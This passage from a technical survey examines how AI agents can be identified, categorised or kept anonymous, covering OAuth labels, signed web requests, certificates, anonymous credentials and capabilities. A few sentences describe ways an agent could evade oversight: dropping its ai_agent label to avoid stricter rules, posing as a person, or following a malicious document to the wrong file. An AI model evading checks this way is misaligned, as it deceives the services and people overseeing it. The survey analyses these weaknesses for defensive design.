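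The rule's benefit is less clear for agents. If the vendor gave one run of Ledger the first role and another run the second, the lists would satisfy the rule, but both runs would use the same model and instructions and might well make the same mistake.

### A label for AI agents

OAuth has no standard way to state what kind of thing a client or subject is. *OAuth 2.0 Entity Profiles* (Mora, Dingle and McGuinness, 2026) proposes a small vocabulary for this, with seven initial values: user, device, native_app, web_app, browser_app, service and ai_agent. Vendors can add their own. The document is an individual draft (version 01, April 2026, expires 17 October 2026), and McGuinness's instance profile takes its ai_agent label from it.

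The draft has two claims for these values. The first, client_profile, describes the software that the client_id identifies, and the second, sub_profile, describes whoever the sub claim identifies. Inside an act entry, as in McGuinness's tokens, sub_profile classifies the actor. Part of Ledger's token might look like this (the values are again invented):

```
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "sub_profile": "user",
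  "client_id": "ledger",
  "client_profile": "service ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ledger",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The invoice service can now apply one rule to every AI agent without keeping a list of agent products. But a service that read only the top-level `sub_profile`, and not the one inside `act`, would get "user" and might give Ledger the same freedom as Priya. Adding category labels does not remove the names from the token, so a service that uses only the labels still receives "priya" and "ledger".

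A client may propose its own client_profile when it registers. The authorisation server must verify the value, and can replace it or add others, but Mora and colleagues leave the method of verification to each server. They suggest checking registries, asking an administrator, inferring the value from other registration data, or relying on an accountable outside party. They admit that it "can be difficult to objectively verify" that something is an AI agent. They define an AI agent by listing typical features, such as autonomy, adaptive behaviour and the ability to initiate actions, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a script that calls a language model once to sort emails is an agent.

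The category label is an assertion by the authorisation server and may be based on the vendor's description of its own product. The incentive to lie about the category depends on how the rules treat agents. If agents face extra confirmations, an agent can avoid them by being registered as an ordinary service. If a company gives agents a faster interface, a plain script can use it by being registered as an agent. Mora and colleagues warn about false claims to "privileged types" such as ai_agent, and describe an attacker who labels a service account as a user.

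Mora and colleagues expect clients to label themselves accurately because a service may penalise behaviour that does not match the label. This works only if somebody notices the mismatch, and an agent that reads invoices through an interface for programs may look much like any other program. A client can also benefit from leaving the label out. When a requester has several labels and the rules conflict, the draft recommends the most restrictive outcome, so a client that drops ai_agent from "service ai_agent" escapes the stricter rule. A service can refuse tokens that lack a label, but the draft also advises services to consider accepting them for compatibility with older systems.

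The draft's example of a longer delegation chain has a smaller problem. A user delegates to an AI agent, which delegates to a backend service. The token has the agent in the outer act entry and the service inside it. This order appears to be backwards, because under the token exchange standard the outer entry is the current actor. A relying party that followed the standard would apply its rule for agents to the backend service's request.

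*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a single-author proposal, combines labels and names more tightly by requiring a token to contain the agent's type, model and provider as well as an instance identifier. Its standard types include "coding" and "retrieval", which describe the agent's purpose, and "autonomous" and "supervised", which describe how closely people watch it. An autonomous coding agent fits two of these types, so two vendors could honestly describe the same agent differently.

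### Cloud roles and service accounts

For years, cloud providers have let copies of a program share a role. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator creates a role, attaches permissions to it and writes a trust policy that specifies who may use it. A program that satisfies the policy requests the role and receives temporary credentials. If fifty copies of the program do this, AWS gives them all the same permissions.

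The caller also chooses a session name, which AWS records in its logs beside the role. Run 0412 could name its session "run-0412", but also "run-0977" or "test". AWS does not check by default that the name is unique or true, although an administrator can restrict it in the trust policy. The name is more reliable if the program obtains the role through one of Amazon's virtual machines, because AWS then sets the name to the machine's identifier.

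AWS ordinarily verifies the caller's right to the role but repeats the session name without checking it. A false session name could send investigators after the wrong run, but it gives the caller no additional permissions. Anyone who falsely claimed the role would get all its permissions, so AWS first makes callers prove, with other credentials, that the role's trust policy covers them.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many copies of a program, has a similar arrangement. The copies usually share a service account, an account for software rather than a person, and administrators write access rules for that account. Current Kubernetes tokens also contain the name and unique identifier of the pod, the unit in which a copy runs. The system that started the pod supplies these values, so the program cannot choose them, whereas it can choose an AWS session name. But if a vendor ran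 fifty Ledger sessions inside one pod, these values would not identify which session had taken an action.

Both systems assign permissions by class while keeping some record of the individual in the credential or the log. They show that category rules work at large scale, but they are weak evidence about credentials that hide the individual. Some organisations go further and give every copy the same long-lived key, so anyone who steals the key can pass as a member of the class.

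### Signed requests from web agents

Many agents have no account or token for the websites they visit. They usually identify themselves in the User-Agent header, where any program can write the name of a well-known crawler, or the website recognises them by their network addresses. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group aims to replace these methods with signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a working group draft, so it has more standing than the individual drafts, though it is not yet a standard. Version 00 is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027.

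1. The agent's operator publishes one or more public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and gives the address in a header called Signature-Agent. The signature must cover at least the website's name or the full address of the request.
3. The website fetches the keys from that address, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can count, allow or block requests under that address.

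The address is the identifier, so the operator can change keys without losing its reputation. The operator can use one address for the whole company or separate ones for different agents. If Ledger's vendor signs the requests of all 1,000 runs under one address, websites can identify the vendor or product but not the run. Meunier and Major prefer keys that stand for a role, a company or an automated program, such as "example-crawler-v1", to personal keys, which websites could use to track somebody. They also recommend a unique key pair for each automated client so that websites can attribute requests, but do not say whether "client" means the product or each running copy.

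A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major aim only to let a website tell that it is dealing with the same party as before. They state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the website should allow the request.

This makes it hard to impersonate an operator that a website already knows. An attacker who writes that operator's address in the header gains nothing without its key, because websites must check the signature before basing any decision on the address. But anybody can publish a key at a new address, so an attacker could choose a respectable-sounding name and switch to another once websites blocked it. A website that admitted every agent with a valid signature would admit agents from anybody who can host a file, so the category "agents that sign their requests"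 is nearly useless for identifying trustworthy ones.

*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion individual draft from May, revised in June, defines a file that operators can publish to state an agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator writes this file, so a signature on a request does not show that the stated purpose is true.

The protocol also cannot identify agents that pose as people, since they can leave their requests unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that most web requests have no signature and that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing one. The category "signed agent" is therefore useful to operators who want websites to recognise their agents, but unsigned requests can still come from people, ordinary programs or agents that are concealing what they are.

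### Certificates for tested agents

A service may care more about whether anybody has tested an agent than about its name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses certificates that state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive information. A user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor could make these statements. If services prefer certified agents, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify for certification.

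Hsu and colleagues describe such a certificate for banks in more detail. Their Agent Reliability Profile supports the claim that an agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment D, they write the boundary as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the level of autonomy, O the conditions in which the agent operates, A⁺ and A⁻ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. A profile starts as "asserted" when the bank compiles its own evidence. It becomes "validated" after tests in the bank's environment, and "verified" if a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A relying party that accepts any profile, without looking at its level, may be accepting the bank's description of its own agent.

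The class is narrow because a profile applies to a deployment with a particular model version, set of tools, credentials and operating environment, not to a vendor or product. A new model version or an additional tool can void the profile or require new tests. If Ledger's vendor changed the model, all 1,000 runs could fall outside the class at once.

Hsu and colleagues propose a shared baseline for platforms on which employees build many agents. They report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on one platform. The platform's own profile would set a limit, for example that no agent on it can perform a prohibited action, and each agent would inherit that guarantee. One counterexample would disprove the claim and void the profile of every agent that relies on it. The baseline covers only containment, so an agent could stay within the limit and still produce bad work.

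*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) defines a digital certificate that contains an agent's name, a trust level from 0 to 4 and optionally a class such as "Financial Agent". It is an individual draft (version 03, dated 31 July 2026, expiring on 26 January 2027). Level 0 agents should only read data, level 2 agents may change it, and level 3 agents may make payments if their listed capabilities allow it. Level 4 agents may also take destructive actions, such as deleting data, but these always need a person's approval. A certificate authority vouches for the certificate's contents, but the checks for level 2 "may include" sanctions screening, validation of the owner or a review of company policy. Two authorities could therefore award the same level after quite different checks, and a falsely obtained level 3 could let an agent spend money.

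An accurate certificate must also belong to the agent that presents it. Otherwise, an untested agent could present Ledger's certificate and receive the access that services reserve for tested agents. Even proof that an agent holds the matching key would not show that it still runs the tested model and tools. Chan and colleagues list how to match a certificate to the agent instance behind it as an open question.

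They also give the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which sold privacy certificates to websites and often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman, which they cite, found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This is adverse selection, because a seal that is easy to get is most useful to websites that would otherwise struggle to win visitors' trust. The same could happen with agents if certifiers depend on vendors' fees and nobody audits the certifiers.

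### The duty to disclose an AI

The European Union's AI Act requires one category claim by law. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026 and exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help companies meet the duty, but Article 50(1) does not require an identifier or cryptographic proof, and a sentence at the start of a phone call can be enough.

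The provider is responsible for the statement, and the listener usually cannot check it. An agent that falsely claims to be a person, or lets people assume it is one, gains trust that they would have withheld from a machine, and it may get into places that admit only people. The Act discourages this with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies outside the reach of European regulators face less risk of a fine. Silence on a call doesn't show that the caller is human, just as a missing signature doesn't show that a web request came from a person.

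The duty protects people, so it probably does not require an ai_agent label when Ledger requests invoices from the invoice service's server. If Ledger calls one of the firm's customers about an overdue bill, the customer has to know that the caller is an AI, but does not have to know which run of Ledger it is.

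## Proving membership of a category while hiding the member

A category label doesn't hide the holder's identity if the rest of the credential reveals it. Ledger's token may describe it only as an "AI agent", but the token also contains a key fingerprint, which lets the invoice service recognise the same run when it returns. Since 1991, cryptographers have been designing credentials that prove membership of a class and nothing more. Some keep the member permanently anonymous. Others let a service recognise a returning member without letting two services match their records, and others let someone with a special key identify the member later.

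Cryptographers developed schemes for proving membership anonymously mostly for people and computer chips. The main obstacle to using these schemes for AI agents is that agents are software, which is much easier to copy than a person or a chip.

### One key for everybody

In the simplest design, Ledger's vendor generates one key pair, gives the private key to every run and publishes the public key. When a run asks for invoices, the invoice service sends it a random number to sign. All 1,000 runs sign with the same key, so N is 1,000 even for the vendor.

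*Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (Camenisch, 2004) rejects this shared-key design for security chips because once somebody extracts and publishes one chip's key, nobody can distinguish real chips from fake ones. If each of 1,000 runs of Ledger had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the key, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The vendor would then have to replace the key in every run at once, without knowing which run had leaked it.

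Another option is to give each member its own key and have a trusted intermediary hide that key from the service. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardises a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), tried this first. Each TPM has a permanent key. For each transaction, the TPM generates a fresh key and sends it to a "privacy certification authority", which recognises the permanent key and certifies the fresh one. The service receives only the fresh key and its certificate.

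An OAuth authorisation server could similarly authenticate run 0412, then issue a token, bound to a fresh key, that identifies the run only as "an instance of Ledger". This needs no new cryptography, and it may be enough where the authorisation server and the service are independent of each other.

Camenisch objects that the authority must take part in every transaction, and that the authority and the service can identify the chip by combining their records. He also doubts that anybody would run such an authority. This doubt matters less for OAuth, which already depends on authorisation servers. Combined records remain a problem, particularly where one company runs both the authorisation server and the service.

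### Group signatures and ring signatures

In a group signature scheme, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, each member has its own private key but the whole group has one public key. For agents, the scheme's five algorithms would work as follows:

1. Setup creates the group's public key, an issuing key for admitting members and an opening key for identifying signers.
2. Join admits run 0412. The run chooses a secret, and the holder of the issuing key certifies it and records who has joined.
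3. Sign lets the run sign a request with its secret and certificate.
4. Verify lets the invoice service check the signature against the group's public key. The service learns only whether some member signed.
5. Open lets the holder of the opening key find out which member signed.

To make opening possible, the signer commonly encrypts its identity under the opener's public key and includes the result in the signature, with a proof that the encrypted identity matches its certificate. The invoice service can't read the identity, but it can verify that the opener can. N is therefore 1,000 for the service and 1 for the opener, which makes the choice of opener important for accountability.

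Early papers on group signatures used many informal and sometimes ambiguous security requirements. *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, showed that two formal requirements, anonymity and traceability, imply the rest. Anonymity means that nobody without the opening key can tell which member signed. Traceability means that members cannot, even by working together, produce a signature that the key holder fails to trace to one of them. This model assumed a fixed membership. A 2004 paper with the same main title, by Bellare, Shi and Zhang, covered groups that members join over time, as runs of an agent would. *Short Group Signatures*, by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), presented group signatures about as long as an ordinary RSA signature, roughly 200 bytes.

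Ring signatures have no opener who can reveal which member signed. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, describes a scheme in which the signer chooses any set of public keys that includes its own. It signs with its own private key and the other members' public keys, and the signature shows only that somebody in the set made it. The scheme has no manager or joining procedure, and Bresson, Stern and Szydlo point out that the other members may not know they are in the set.

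If Ledger's vendor published a list of its runs' public keys, run 0412 could sign a request in a way that proved the signer was one of the 1,000 listed runs without revealing which. The service would have to check every key in the signature against the list, because an outsider could otherwise add its own key and sign with that. In the original scheme, the signature also grows with the number of keys. If one of the runs leaked Priya's invoices, no key would reveal which run had signed, and investigators would have to consider all 1,000 unless other records narrowed the search.

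### A secret, a certificate and a pseudonym

The Trusted Computing Group later added a protocol called Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) to its chip specification. Camenisch describes DAA as a group signature scheme without the power to open signatures, but with a way to detect compromised members. If an agent used it in place of a chip, the steps would be:

1. The agent chooses a secret number, f.
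2. The issuer checks that the agent belongs to the class and signs a certificate on f. The agent sends f in a disguised ("blinded") form, so the issuer knows which agent it is admitting but does not learn f.
3. When the agent visits a service, it computes a pseudonym, ζ^f. The base ζ comes from a hash of the service's name, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number.
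4. The agent sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the agent has a certificate on some secret and that it computed the pseudonym from the same secret.

The service never receives f or the certificate, so it cannot use them to impersonate the agent.

The arithmetic can be done by hand with the prime 23. With this prime, the agent gets ζ by hashing the service's name and squaring the result. Suppose the invoice service's name hashes to 2 and a calendar service's name to 3, so ζ is 4 for the invoice service and 9 for the calendar service. An agent with f = 3 computes 4³ = 64 for the invoice service, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. For the calendar service it computes 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16. A second agent has f = 7.

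| Agent's secret | Pseudonym at the invoice service (ζ = 4) | Pseudonym at the calendar service (ζ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 3 | 18 | 16 |
| f = 7 | 8 | 4 |

The invoice service recognises 18 as the same agent each time it returns. The service can count 18's requests or block 18, but the number does not identify the run. If the two services compare their records, they cannot link 18 and 16 to one agent from the numbers alone.

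In a group this small, the services could still link the agent's two pseudonyms. The powers of 4 modulo 23 begin 4, 16, 18, so 18 must come from f = 3, and 9³ then gives the agent's other pseudonym. The powers of 4 take only eleven different values, so anybody can search them all. Camenisch mentions secrets of around 200 bits, which would leave about 2²⁰⁰ candidates. Some attacks are faster than trying each candidate, but designers choose the group so that these are infeasible too.

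The toy case also shows why ζ has to come from a hash. In it, 9 is the eighth power of 4 modulo 23. Anybody who knows this can compute 18⁸, which is 16, and turn one pseudonym into the other without finding f. If services could choose their own bases, the calendar service could choose a known power of the invoice service's base. Hashing the name prevents this because nobody knows how the resulting bases are related.

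The part of the zero-knowledge proof that shows the agent knows f can also be done by hand. The agent with f = 3 picks a random number, say r = 5, and sends 4⁵, which is 12 modulo 23. The service replies with a random challenge, say c = 4. The agent answers with s = r + cf = 17, which reduces to 6 because the powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps. The service checks that 4⁶ equals 12 × 18⁴ modulo 23, and both sides come to 2. The random r hides f in the answer, but if the agent reused r with a different challenge, the service could combine the two answers and solve for f. DAA's full proof also covers the certificate, and the agent computes the challenge from a hash so that the service doesn't have to send one.

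### What a service can link

In DAA, the choice of base determines whether visits can be linked. If the invoice service always uses the same name, it can recognise an agent for as long as the agent keeps its secret. If the service adds the date to the name, the agent gets a new pseudonym each day. An agent can also pick a random base for each visit. The service then cannot link the visits, so it cannot limit how often the agent makes them.

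The two sides must agree on a base, but they want different things from it. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, point out that DAA doesn't specify who may use a particular basename, so several services could share one and link an agent's visits across all of them. An agent could guard against this by keeping a list of who has used each basename, but the researchers consider this impractical for ordinary users over the long life of a DAA key.

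They also found a way to break the anonymity. In the original protocol, the agent sends the issuer a pseudonym when it joins, using a base derived from the issuer's name. Suppose Ledger's vendor issues certificates and also runs a service under the same name, with base 4. The agent with f = 3 sends 18 when it joins, and the vendor knows at that point which run it is. The agent sends 18 again when it uses the service, so the vendor can identify the run. A company that registers its own users could easily use one name for both roles without any bad intention. The fix is to put a 0 before the name when hashing it for joining and a 1 for later visits, which gives different bases.

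A sound protocol hides an agent only if nothing else in the request identifies it. Smyth and colleagues note that the communication channel must also support anonymity. If run 0412 sent a fresh pseudonym on each visit but always connected from its own network address or signed its DPoP proofs with the same key, the service could link the visits by that address or key.

### Blocking a member nobody can name

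If an agent's secret becomes public, every service can block its use. Suppose f = 3 leaks. The invoice service computes 4³ and refuses pseudonym 18, while the calendar service refuses 16. This also works with random bases, because the agent must send the base with the pseudonym and the service can raise that base to the leaked secret. Camenisch notes that the list of leaked secrets needs no official publisher. The certificate leaks with the secret, so anybody can use it to check that the secret belonged to a real member.

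Blocking reduces the original holder's privacy, because once f is public, anybody with a service's old records can compute the agent's pseudonyms and link its past visits, including legitimate ones from before the theft. Blocking also fails against a thief who keeps f private, because the services don't know which f to block.

Brickell and Li's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a variant of DAA that Intel adopted, adds a way to block an agent without knowing its secret. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues describe the method in *One TPM to Bind Them All*. Every signature contains a base and a pseudonym, and a service can put the pair from a harmful request on a blocklist. Before accepting a new request, the service asks the agent to prove in zero knowledge that its secret did not produce any pair on the list. If the list contained the pair (4, 18), the agent with f = 7 could prove that 4⁷ is not 18,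 but the agent with f = 3 could not give such a proof, because its secret produced the pair. The agent needs a proof for every entry, so the work grows with the list.

These methods have been widely used in hardware. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processors a readable serial number, but dropped it from later models after privacy advocates objected. EPID lets a chip prove that it is genuine without such a number, and Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. These keys authenticate the device but not any AI agent running on it.

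### Showing one attribute and hiding the rest

An anonymous credential can contain several facts, of which the holder reveals only some. This is called selective disclosure. DAA's certificate is a Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature, which can cover a list of values as well as the secret. If m₁ states that the agent has passed a bank's tests and m₂ gives its region, the signature consists of three numbers A, e and v such that

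Z ≡ A^e · R₀^f · R₁^m₁ · R₂^m₂ · S^v (mod M)

where Z, R₀, R₁, R₂, S and M belong to the issuer's public key. To show only the test result, the agent reveals m₁. The service divides both sides by R₁^m₁, and the agent proves in zero knowledge that it knows values of A, e, v, f and m₂ that satisfy what remains.

The agent cannot send A itself, because services could use it as a serial number to recognise the agent. It can disguise A by picking a random r and using A·S^r in place of A and v − er in place of v. The equation still holds because the extra powers of S cancel. The agent can pick a new r for every visit, so two services that pool their records will find different values of A·S^r.

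BBS signatures, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, use a different branch of mathematics to offer the same kind of selective disclosure with shorter signatures.

As with ordinary category claims, hiding m₂ does not help if m₁ is already unique. An expiry time accurate to the second would identify almost every run of Ledger, so an agent would do better to keep the time hidden and prove only that its credential has not expired.

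### When the holder is software

A TPM keeps its secret inside a chip, but an agent usually keeps its secret in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the machine can copy it. Anonymity protects the honest holder, but it also makes a copied credential harder to detect. With a named credential, the invoice service might notice run 0412 making requests from two continents at once. If the credential is anonymous and the base is random, the thief's requests look like any other member's, and the service has no history to compare them with.

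One response is to keep the agent's secret in a chip too. A TPM does the calculation that needs the secret, such as s = r + cf in the toy proof, and the host computer assembles the rest of the signature. An intruder on the computer can get signatures from the chip but cannot copy the secret elsewhere. This suits a device with one chip better than a server with hundreds of runs. If all the runs on a server used the chip's secret, the pseudonym would identify the server and N would count machines. A run that moved to another server would also lose access to the secret.

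Hardware can also have flaws. According to Camenisch and colleagues, Acar and others pointed out that the TPM 2.0 commands let the surrounding computer make the chip raise any number to the power of its secret and return the result. On one common type of 256-bit curve, this could reduce the protection from 128 bits to 85. It also let an intruder who took over the computer identify anonymous signatures that the chip had made earlier. A proposed fix for a separate weakness would have let a manipulated chip leak information through a random number in each signature. Camenisch and colleagues designed commands that avoid these problems, and the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes by the time the paper appeared.

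### Credentials with a limited number of uses

Another response is to accept that credentials will be copied and limit what the copies can do. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, ask how a game company could stop a million people from playing on one licence if players prove only that they have a licence. Under their scheme, a member can authenticate anonymously up to n times per period, such as 100 times an hour. A member that exceeds the limit reveals its public key.

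The member obtains a "dispenser" from the issuer, which contains its private key, a secret seed and the issuer's signature on both. When it uses token number i in period t, it sends two numbers. The serial number S is a random-looking function of the seed, t and i. The tag is

E = pk · F^R

where pk is the member's public key, F is another random-looking number that depends on the seed, t and i, and R is a random number that the service chooses. The member also proves in zero knowledge that it computed S and E correctly from a valid dispenser and that i is between 0 and n − 1.

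A single tag reveals nothing about the member, because F masks pk. But there are only n serial numbers in each period, so a member that authenticates n + 1 times has to repeat one. The two tags with the same serial number share pk and F but almost certainly differ in R, which is enough to work out pk.

The earlier agent with f = 3 has the public key 4³ = 18 modulo 23. If F = 2 and the first service chooses R = 2, the tag is 18 × 2² = 72, which leaves 3 modulo 23. If the second service chooses R = 1, the tag is 18 × 2 = 36, which leaves 13. Dividing the first tag by the second gives F = 2, because 13 × 2 = 26, which leaves 3. Dividing the second tag by F then gives 18, the agent's public key. An optional extension lets the issuer and the services trace all the other tokens from the same dispenser, past and future.

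The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues needs far less computation than the earlier one by Damgård and colleagues, which allowed one use per period. The earlier scheme needed 57 + 68k exponentiations, the most demanding step in this kind of cryptography, where 2^−k is the probability that a cheat succeeds. Limiting that probability to about one in a million (k = 20) would take 1,417 exponentiations. The newer scheme needs 13 for one use per period and 35 for the general case, although its exponentiations are somewhat more complicated.

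Suppose a thief copies run 0412's dispenser, which has a limit of 100 requests an hour. If both copies start at token 0, the second copy's first request repeats a serial number and exposes the theft. But the proof does not require members to use tokens in order, so a careful thief can start at token 99 and work downwards. Nobody notices as long as the two copies together make no more than 100 requests an hour. The scheme therefore guarantees a limit on the copies' combined use, but not that anyone will detect the theft.

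When a repeat occurs, it reveals the public key of run 0412, not the thief's. This tells the issuer which credential to revoke, but it is not evidence that the run misbehaved. The services must also share a database of serial numbers, or each would accept a token that another had already seen. They must agree on the time as well, because a member that could present different periods to different services would get extra tokens.

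Agents could also go over the limit by accident. If a platform restores run 0412 from a saved copy, the run may lose its record of which tokens it has used and repeat one. The paper describes a variant for sensors that reset in the same way. In this variant, services can still recognise a repeated token, but the member stays anonymous until it has repeated more than a set number of them. A platform that often restarts its agents would probably need this variant.

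The limit applies to each dispenser. A vendor that can start runs at will could collect a dispenser for each run, so the issuer would have to check that it was not issuing many dispensers to the same agent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI agents

Very little of this cryptography seems to be used in practice for AI agents, and the agent-specific work is at the research stage. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, September 2026) reports a prototype in which an agent proves in zero knowledge that its request satisfies a policy.

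The agent sends a gateway its identifier, a hash of its plan, a number used only once and a timestamp. It keeps its secret, its authorisation attributes and the plan private. Its proof is meant to show that the agent knows the secret behind the identifier, that the private plan matches the hash, and that the attributes and the plan satisfy the policy. The gateway checks the proof and separately checks that the number is new and the timestamp is recent, so that nobody can replay an old request.

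In 20 runs of the prototype on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, the agent took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the inputs and 352 to generate the proof, and the gateway took an average of 309 to verify it. The proof was 805 bytes long. The times include starting a new program for each step, so they give little indication of how fast the cryptography would be in a service that was already running. Still, a delay of this size might be acceptable if an agent needed one proof for a whole plan, but less so if it needed one for every tool it used.

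The prototype's circuit, the set of equations that the proof has to satisfy, may be too small for the second part of the proof. It contains 531 constraints in total, whereas SHA-256, the hash function that the agent applies to its plan, usually takes tens of thousands. The prototype may therefore compute the hash outside the proof, which would let a dishonest agent get one plan approved under the policy and send the hash of another.

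The paper lists several other limits. Nobody has independently audited the circuit, and the proof system depends on somebody carrying out a one-time setup honestly. Changing the policy requires a new circuit. A valid proof shows only that the policy allows the request, and the agent might then do something else.

The prototype also does not hide which agent is asking. The identifier is part of the public statement, so the gateway can recognise the same agent every time, and N is 1. The plan and the reason the policy allows it stay private. To hide the agent among the 1,000 runs of Ledger, the designers would have to make the identifier private and have the proof show that it was on an approved list.

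Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list four other proposals, all 2025 preprints, that use zero-knowledge proofs for agents. DIAP proves who owns an agent's identity, Binding Agent ID ties an agent to its user and its code, the Aegis Protocol proves compliance with a policy, and zk-MCP audits messages between agents without revealing them. In their comparison, the first three also deal with establishing the agent's identity, which suggests they are closer to identifying individual agents than to hiding them in a class.

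## Proving the permission instead of the agent

When run 0412 of Ledger asks for an invoice, the invoice service could require only proof that somebody with authority over the invoice has allowed the request, without checking which agent is asking or what kind of agent it is. People who favour this approach think identity and category checks are wrong to start with the requester, establishing something about it and then looking up what such a requester may do.

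*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, proposes replacing the question "Who are you?" with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" The report is an early draft (version 0.1) for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards. The foundation has not ratified it, and the draft's abstract is still a placeholder.

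They start from seven features of everyday sharing, listed by Marc Stiegler, that online systems support poorly:

- Dynamic: Priya can share access without undue delay.
- Attenuated: she can share part of her permission.
- Chained: the recipient can pass the permission on.
- Composable: the recipient can use permissions from several people in one request.
- Revocable: she can withdraw what she shared.
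- Accountable: each person who delegates can make somebody responsible for that delegation.
- Cross-organisation: all this works between organisations that don't trust each other or share information.

A list of names attached to each file does badly on several of these. If Priya adds Bob to a file's list and he wants Carol to read the file too, he has to ask Priya. If she is away, he may give Carol his password. OAuth token exchange does better than the argument suggests. It lets an agent obtain a narrower token for a sub-agent, and Bucci and colleagues count automated exchange as dynamic, but the authorisation server has to take part in every exchange.

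### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to act on it. A simple example is a web link with a long random string in it. Nobody can guess the link, and anyone who has it can read one document and no others.

The usual argument for capabilities comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls his account "nearly true". Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there called STAT, so the engineers let it write to any file in the directory. The directory also contained BILL, the company's billing records.

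Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose BILL, the file that held the billing records. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user with no right to change BILL could not supply a capability for it.

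### The same mistake with an agent

Suppose Priya's firm gives Ledger a role that can read and write every file in its accounts folder. Tom, a trainee, may read the March invoices and write to his own folder. He asks Ledger to summarise the invoices and save the result as payments.csv, which is already the name of the firm's payment record.

If the file service checks the agent's identity, it finds a genuine run of Ledger with permission to write to the folder. Checking the role gives the same result. Either way, Ledger overwrites the payment record, and the log correctly records run 0412.

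With capabilities, Tom's software would send Ledger one capability to read the March invoices and another to write to one of Tom's files. Ledger would use only these capabilities, and none of its own permissions. Since Tom cannot supply a capability for payments.csv, the service would refuse the write.

A delegated OAuth token that names Tom as the principal and Ledger as the actor could also prevent the damage if the service required both to have permission. But that rule would stop Ledger from updating its own usage log, which Tom has no right to change. Ledger could use its own token for the log and Tom's for the summary, but the program around the model would have to choose the right token every time, much as Tymshare's compiler had to switch between its two authorities.

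The broad role is hard to avoid if the service checks only the agent. Karp, who edited the foundation's report, pointed out on a W3C mailing list in 2022 that a program checked under its own identity needs permission for every resource any user might name.

Capabilities work less well when nobody knows in advance which files a task needs. If Tom asks Ledger to find out why the firm overpaid a supplier, he can't choose the files beforehand. He could give Ledger a capability for the whole folder, but a malicious document could direct Ledger to the wrong file in it. He could approve each file as Ledger asks for it, but he might approve requests without reading them, as NIST warns. Bucci and colleagues suggest automated rules that refer unclear cases to a person. They acknowledge that such rules are hard to write and that the component applying them probably cannot be a language model.

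### Narrowing a permission step by step

An agent that passes on a permission should be able to narrow it (attenuation) but not broaden it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple way to do this. A macaroon is a token made up of an identifier, a list of conditions ("caveats") and a short code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

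Suppose the file service gives run 0412 permission to read and write the March folder. The service has a secret key K and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "id-81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = /march")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read or write")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. Run 0412 receives the identifier, the two caveats and s2, but not K, s0 or s1. At 14:25 it starts run 0977, which needs to read one invoice within the next ten minutes. Run 0412 continues the calculation itself:

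```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "file = /march/117.pdf")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation = read")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "time < 14:35")
```

It gives run 0977 the identifier, all five caveats and s5. When 0977 asks for the invoice, the file service repeats the calculation from K, checks that the result is s5, and then checks every caveat against the request. Reading 117.pdf at 14:30 satisfies all five. Writing to the file fails the fourth, and reading it at 14:36 fails the fifth.

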